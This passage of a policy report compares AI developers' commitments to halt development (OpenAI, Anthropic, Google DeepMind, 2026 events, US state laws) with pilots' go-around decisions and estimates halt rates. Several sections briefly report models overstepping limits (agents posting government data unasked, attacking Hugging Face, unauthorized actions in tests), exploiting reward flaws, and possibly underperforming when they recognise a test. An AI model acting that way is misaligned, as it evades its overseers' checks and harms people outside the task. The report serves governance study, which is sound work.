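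| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A corporate governance body |
| Is the halt required? | Only in the two situations | Yes, until safeguards are adequate | Yes, until the body accepts the safety case |
| If competitors don't match it | The duty to delay may lapse | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Google DeepMind may not follow the framework |

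At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

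This is a real duty to stop, but the company's leadership judges whether the safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objected that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI can also relax the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed before making any adjustment, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

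Anthropic's trigger has two parts. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses that threshold if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

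Whether Anthropic must then delay depends on its competitors. Suppose it has a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make the argument. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
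- If a competitor is close behind and can't make that argument, neither rule applies and Anthropic may continue.

A single careless competitor is therefore enough to cancel the duty, and a company facing one would feel the most pressure to keep going. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the choice to the company.

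Anthropic has one useful check on decisions to continue. If its case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

Google DeepMind presents its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry, and whether it adopts them may depend on what other developers do. Its firmest rule is that it won't make a model at a critical capability level generally available until its governance body has accepted the argument that the model is safe.

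### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was much simpler. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

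Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to meet the industry standard alone. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

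The argument has some force, but almost any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals could use it to justify continuing. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the unconditional promise because it expected the promise to become harmful, before any pause had given the lead to someone worse.

People disagree about how firm a promise Anthropic had made. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, in a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the policy was more binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counters that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied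 on when making important decisions. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the text allowed for revision but its headline was a commitment not to train.

In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought doing so was appropriate. This statement authorizes a halt in advance but does not require one.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

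*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on November 10, 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the automated-research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded that the model did not meet the threshold by itself.

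The measurement is very uncertain. In an August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost certainly smaller than the error in the estimate. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

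Anthropic also revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Meeting the condition didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy instead calls for ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of the models' behavior, and reports that outsiders review. Whether the policy required a delay would also depend on the state of the competition. Anthropic told investors only that it was "evaluating the implications".

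### Halts that have happened

The clearest case under a written rule came in August 2026. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. The halt was partial because work that met the requirements, which OpenAI apparently considered sufficient, could continue. By November, OpenAI had introduced a publicly available model called GPT-6.2 Astra.

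OpenAI's other two halts followed incidents. It stopped development in July after the disclosure of a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI startup. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its latest models in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal government websites. In one case, the agents had posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

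These are substantial decisions, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have linked either of them to one of its capability thresholds. They show that the company will stop after something has visibly gone wrong, but they are weaker evidence of what it does when a test result crosses a threshold and nothing has gone wrong yet.

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30, less than three weeks after the filing. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the decision proactive rather than a response to an incident.

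It is slightly unclear what Anthropic halted. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay in training, whereas *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

It is also unclear how much stopping would hurt a developer. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, but one morning's trading is little evidence of how many customers or researchers a company might lose in a longer pause. OpenAI says its own pause in training and evaluation hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on the site ai-today.org.

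### Limits that every developer would share

If competition puts a developer that stops alone at a disadvantage, developers could all agree to stop at the same point. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, proposes agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

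OpenAI proposes that the first check concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check, and those details would determine whether any developer ever had to stop.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a floor that developers agreed not to go below.

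Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. A developer at the agreed floor could therefore keep making its model more powerful this way and never reach the trigger.

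Amodei suggested a different kind of halt, a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues for slowing down and for laws with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Nolan reports that Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A waiting period avoids the argument about whether safeguards are adequate, because it runs for a fixed time whatever the developer thinks of them. Someone still has to decide which models are significantly more powerful.

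### What state laws require

Three US states have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but is also the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

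None of these is a duty to halt. SB 53 could still help enforce a company's promise to halt, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But the frameworks written for the law may not be the ones described above. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements, and Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate documents. A promise to halt may be enforceable only if it appears in the framework written for the law.

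### Why there is no compliance rate

To calculate a compliance rate, we need to know how often a trigger was met and how often the developer then stopped. For the second count, the public record contains the four cases above. Those four halts would give a rate of 100 percent if the companies' rules called for four halts in 2026, but 10 percent if the rules called for 40. Outsiders have no information that rules out either figure.

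Even the number of halts depends on who is counting. Condon calls the September pause OpenAI's second in three months, which leaves out the partial halt in August. Only the August halt was an announced response to a written threshold, so dividing all four halts by the number of triggers would mix halts that followed a rule with voluntary ones.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must discuss whether it has crossed the relevant thresholds. But it can redact the public version, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August identifies one of the models it assesses only as "Model 2". METR says the redactions kept it from communicating, among other things, forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its November decision. At least 200 employees receive the full reports, so people inside the company could attempt a count.

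Anthropic has also admitted to breaking its own rules. A 2024 review found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and the next version of its policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The planned outside reviews will likewise check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether it made the right decision about a model.

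OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, called for common measurements and incident reporting across the industry. Common measurements could eventually supply the missing count if developers also had to publish each time a model crossed a threshold. Incident reports alone could not supply it, because a model can cross a threshold in testing without causing an incident.

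## Which of aviation's findings carry over to AI developers?

The 3 percent go-around rate after unstable approaches can't be used to predict how often AI developers will stop, because developers have far more time than pilots but also more to lose by stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work in 2026. The finding most likely to carry over is that people can fail to stop even when they are permitted and required to, and have been promised that nobody will punish them. Recommendations for developers are mostly inference, because few authors have compared the two fields and nobody seems to have tested the comparison.

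### Who has compared them

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) comes closest to addressing this question. Perez asks how law can ensure that someone can halt a dangerous AI system, and lists six ways a stop could fail. In one, an agent sells off a portfolio before its owner can react, and in another, a smart oven overheats while the only person at home is a child without an account. The last is the unstable approach, where the stop is "available, mandated, and unused". Perez concludes that neither the means nor the duty to stop produces the decision to stop.

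Perez says in a note that aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. This is too optimistic, since at most a quarter of commercial aircraft have such warnings, and the captain at Yogyakarta continued his approach despite 15 warnings from an older system. Perez's article is also mainly about systems already in use, whereas developers' pre-authorized halts usually apply to models in training or awaiting release.

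*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) borrows from aviation's efforts to get junior staff to speak up. In its hypothetical AI project, run by the US government, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately by telling one designated colleague, who would carry out the instruction. The proposal is based on crew resource management, which trains junior crew members to be assertive, and Toyota's andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a report on how developers could restrict or withdraw a released model, also suggests the andon cord.

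Aviation has learned that crews need to act on concerns as well as raise them. At Mangalore, the first officer called for a go-around three times and the captain landed anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse's designated colleague would help because that person's job is to act on the call rather than debate it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, warns against treating safety culture as something a company can install. A culture can make it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one, but the junior pilot still has to do it. A developer could therefore copy the andon cord, which lets factory workers stop a production line, and find that nobody pulls it.

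### Five differences

The last column of this table is inference. It gives the likely effect of each difference on its own, compared with aviation.

| | Pilots | AI developers | Effect on halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About a minute | Days or months | More likely |
| Cost of stopping | Minutes and fuel | Perhaps revenue and a lead over rivals | Less likely |
| How often the choice arises | About once a month | Seldom | More likely, at least at first |
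| Trigger | Recorded numbers | Disputed test results | Less likely |
| Who is in danger | The pilots and everyone on board | Mostly outsiders | Slightly less likely |

Having more time to decide should help AI developers most when a test result is clear. In the written test described earlier, pilots with no aircraft to fly nearly always chose to break off a clearly unstable approach. But they were divided on borderline approaches, and many AI test results are borderline. Extra days also let developers rerun a test or reinterpret a threshold, which a crew at 500 feet can't do.

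A halt may hurt an AI developer more than a go-around hurts an airline, even when the delays are proportionally similar. Ten extra minutes add about 8 percent to a two-hour flight, and a two-week pause adds about the same to a six-month project. But a rival can use those two weeks to get ahead, whereas an airline doesn't lose its passengers because another aircraft lands first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the security work behind its summer pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

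Companies can stop even when the stakes are high. *Deployment Corrections* cites AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, which paused Covid-19 vaccine trials when participants fell ill, despite the race to finish. An independent board investigated, and regulators reviewed its advice before a trial could restart. Stopping may be easier when outsiders share the decision, and easier still when rivals stop too. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pause and other developers pause related work. That would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, but only if rivals kept to the agreement.

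Continuing can also hurt a developer. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Because triggers are rare, a developer has no long record of continuing without incident to reassure it, and each case is unusual enough to reach senior managers. But nobody gets into the habit of stopping either, and the advantage disappears if triggers become routine. *Deployment Corrections* warns of "alert fatigue", and Perez describes an example from a DuPont chemical plant in 2014, where operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensed water. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

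The trigger for a halt is much weaker in AI. A flight recorder captures an aircraft's speed regardless of the captain's judgment, but developers usually judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Models may also recognize a test and deliberately underperform, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reveal the severe misalignment its models later showed in cybersecurity tests. A developer can partly compensate by treating doubt as a reason to stop. In August, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had them.

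Being personally at risk may do less to make people stop than it seems. Pilots are fully exposed to the danger of an unstable approach and still usually land, because most of them don't think the approach is dangerous. Some AI staff may be more worried than pilots are. Perez notes that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a public call in July 2026 for the ability to slow AI development.

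Another difference is that a developer can stop some work and continue the rest, as OpenAI did with Astra, whereas a crew can't partly go around. This makes halts easier to begin and harder to count. Perez, for example, summarizes OpenAI's partial halt as "Development continued".

Nobody has measured these effects, so we can't add them up to predict how often developers would halt. The prospect of losing ground to competitors probably has the largest effect, because developers give it as the reason for making their promises conditional.

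### Protection from blame

Fear of blame probably does little to explain why pilots rarely go around. It could be a bigger obstacle to halts at an AI developer, where someone who delays a release may cost colleagues a lot of money. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from using official dissent channels, even though most of the agencies formally prohibit retaliation. Protection from retaliation is therefore worth having, but it won't affect people who see no danger or assume the decision belongs to someone else.

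A no-fault policy does little about executives, who are more likely to face pressure from investors than punishment from a manager. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends aviation's just culture to AI developers, but notes that Boeing's culture produced irresponsible design choices in an industry known for safety. AI developers design and sell a product, so they are arguably more like Boeing than like a flight crew.

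If anyone can stop work without penalty, some people may do so for bad reasons. Hastings-Woodhouse takes seriously the risk that staff would sabotage the project under the guise of safety, and suggests requiring senior approval for halts of more than an hour. Short halts would lose little time. If 200 people could call one and each did so wrongly once every ten years, there would be 20 mistaken halts a year, or about 20 lost hours. But requiring approval for longer halts returns the decision to the people with the strongest reasons to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse's design gives the final say to a board of technical experts, which most companies would have to create.

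### A trigger that staff believe

Pilots who landed rated the approach as much less risky than those who went around did. A developer's staff might likewise know that a model has crossed a threshold but not believe this makes it dangerous. The threshold should therefore be specific, and the developer should explain what harm it is meant to prevent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy on pausing a score of 25 percent. The developer had promised to pause "when necessary" without specifying what would make it necessary.

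Hastings-Woodhouse also wants staff to report a capability well before it reaches the level that requires a halt. This would work like the call at 1,000 feet, which prepares a crew for the decision at 500.

A developer that waits for evidence nobody disputes will often stop after the harm has happened, because nothing convinces people like an incident. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions during security tests. A developer would do better to agree on what would count as convincing before anyone knows the result, as the crew in the Airbus experiment did when it set a tailwind limit. That crew's limit was above the aircraft's own, however, so someone outside the team should check the number.

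### A written reason to continue

The UK CAA wants a captain who lands from an unstable approach to have a specific hazard in mind that makes going around more dangerous. Similarly, a developer could require anyone who wants to resume work after a trigger to name in writing a specific hazard that makes stopping more dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse goes further and would make stopping the default, whereas a flight crew that hasn't decided what to do lands. The technical team would have to argue at each major stage that continuing is safe, and the board would have to approve by a supermajority.

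Railways were using this principle by 1898. London's Metropolitan Railway rules of that year, which Perez quotes, required a driver who ran over a warning detonator to stop and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

OpenAI now has a similar rule for the most serious alerts from the system that monitors its models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". This is probably the closest thing in AI to the gate on an approach, because it sets a deadline and makes stopping the default. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often staff pause.

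Requiring a written reason may be only a formality, because capable people can justify almost any decision if they have ten days to do it. The CAA can refuse to accept commercial pressure as a reason, but an AI developer may argue that falling behind a careless rival is dangerous. Banning that argument would assume that it is always wrong. A better rule would require the developer to name the rival, give its evidence and state the harm it expects, so that someone could later check whether the prediction came true.

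That check should be part of a review of every decision to continue. A large airline would need several full-time employees for this, but a developer with five cases a year could spend a week on each. Reviewers would provide criticism that the developer wouldn't otherwise get after an uneventful release. They would have to judge the reasoning rather than the outcome, because most bad decisions would also end without an incident. Lawyers may discourage candid records that a court could later obtain, so reviews of the most important cases might be the least frank.

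### Practicing the halt

Pausing a single training run is technically simple, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, and most of the delay would come from getting permission. A rehearsal should therefore include the executives who would give that permission. The US State Department already runs exercises in which staff try to deliver an urgent intelligence warning in under ten minutes.

One of Perez's examples suggests that reminders can help even with a much simpler stop. For more than twenty minutes in February 2026, riders at a subway station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. These are only two events, and news of the death may have had more effect than the campaign.

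Pilots go around far more often in simulators than on real flights, and executives could also readily order a halt in a drill that puts no revenue at risk. Drills are therefore more useful for finding practical problems, such as a missing phone number or a customer who depends on the model, than for predicting what executives will do in a real case.

### A threshold crossed ten days before release

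Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can break into at least 3 of 10 well-defended test networks without human help. Ten days before release, a new model breaks into 4.

In the first scenario, the company has only a no-blame rule, so anyone may call for a halt without suffering for it. The evaluator tells the release team that the result is slightly over the limit. The team reasonably asks for another run, because ten networks are a small sample. In that run, four days later, the model breaks into two networks. Customers already know the release date, and a rival is about to launch its own model. The evaluator isn't afraid of anyone but no longer has a clear reason to object. Executives hear that the results were mixed, and the model goes out on time without anyone having really decided to continue.

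The second result was weak evidence. If the model's true success rate is 40 percent, well above the limit, about one run in six will still produce 2 successes or fewer. With three reruns, the chance of at least one such result is 42 percent, so a team that keeps testing until it gets a pass will often get one even when the model is over the limit.

With the additions, the company has agreed beforehand that a single result over the limit is a trigger and that it will combine any reruns with the first result. The evaluator reports "threshold met" to a designated manager, who stops preparations for the release that day. They have practiced this, so they know who will tell customers. The rerun happens while the release is on hold. Together, the two runs give 6 successes out of 20, or exactly 3 in 10, so the trigger still applies.

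The release team must now argue in writing for continuing. Outside reviewers notice that the model's reasoning in the second run included the possibility that it was in a test, so the lower score may understate its abilities. The chief executive can delay the release for three weeks to add safeguards, or sign a statement explaining why the company should go ahead. If the chief executive signs, the company counts the decision as a continuation, and the reviewers re-examine it three months later.

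These additions make it harder to continue without deciding to, and they stop the team from choosing the more convenient result, but they don't guarantee a halt. If the model was harmless, the company loses three weeks for nothing. Evaluators who know that one result will stop a release may feel pressure to design easier tests, much as first officers might call an unstable approach stable to avoid forcing a go-around.

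OpenAI's handling of Astra resembles the second version in one respect, because doubt was enough to stop some of the work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large training run on August 28, after putting new safety requirements in place. On September 1 it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. But the Hugging Face attack had just made the danger vivid, and OpenAI had no announced release date days away. OpenAI also judged for itself whether Astra met the threshold and whether the safeguards were sufficient, and Axios reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework that defines both.

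### What five cases can show

A developer should measure how often its triggers lead to halts, since airlines discovered their problem only by counting. It would need to record both, and even halts can go undisclosed for months. In August 2026, according to Perez, Anthropic disclosed two earlier delays. It had rolled back part of a model's training in February after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how it earned rewards, and it had frozen some of its training environments in April. Both delays came before the four halts described earlier and Anthropic's summer pause, reported by Nolan, all of which date from the second half of the year.

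The main difficulty is that rare events provide very little evidence. Suppose a developer has had five triggers and has never halted. By the usual 95 percent standard, its true halt rate could still be as high as about 45 percent, because at that rate the chance of five triggers in a row without a halt would be 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent. Similarly, if the developer had halted all five times, its true rate could be as low as about 55 percent.

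| Number of triggers | Highest plausible halt rate after no halts | Lowest plausible halt rate if all led to halts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |

About 100 triggers would have to pass without a halt to show that a developer's halt rate was no higher than the 3 percent found in aviation. Even that number assumes that the triggers are independent and equally likely to cause a halt. In practice the same few executives decide each time, and one bad experience could change all their later decisions.

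Testing a new policy is just as hard. Suppose a developer halts after one of five triggers under its old rules and four of five under its new ones. If the rules made no difference, chance would still split the five halts at least this strongly in favor of the new rules about 10 percent of the time.

More frequent events would give better statistics. OpenAI could report how many of its monitoring alerts staff failed to clear within 30 minutes, and how many of those led to a pause. A low rate would be an early warning that people don't follow the rule, but a high rate would be less informative, because pausing one task for an afternoon is much easier than postponing a release.
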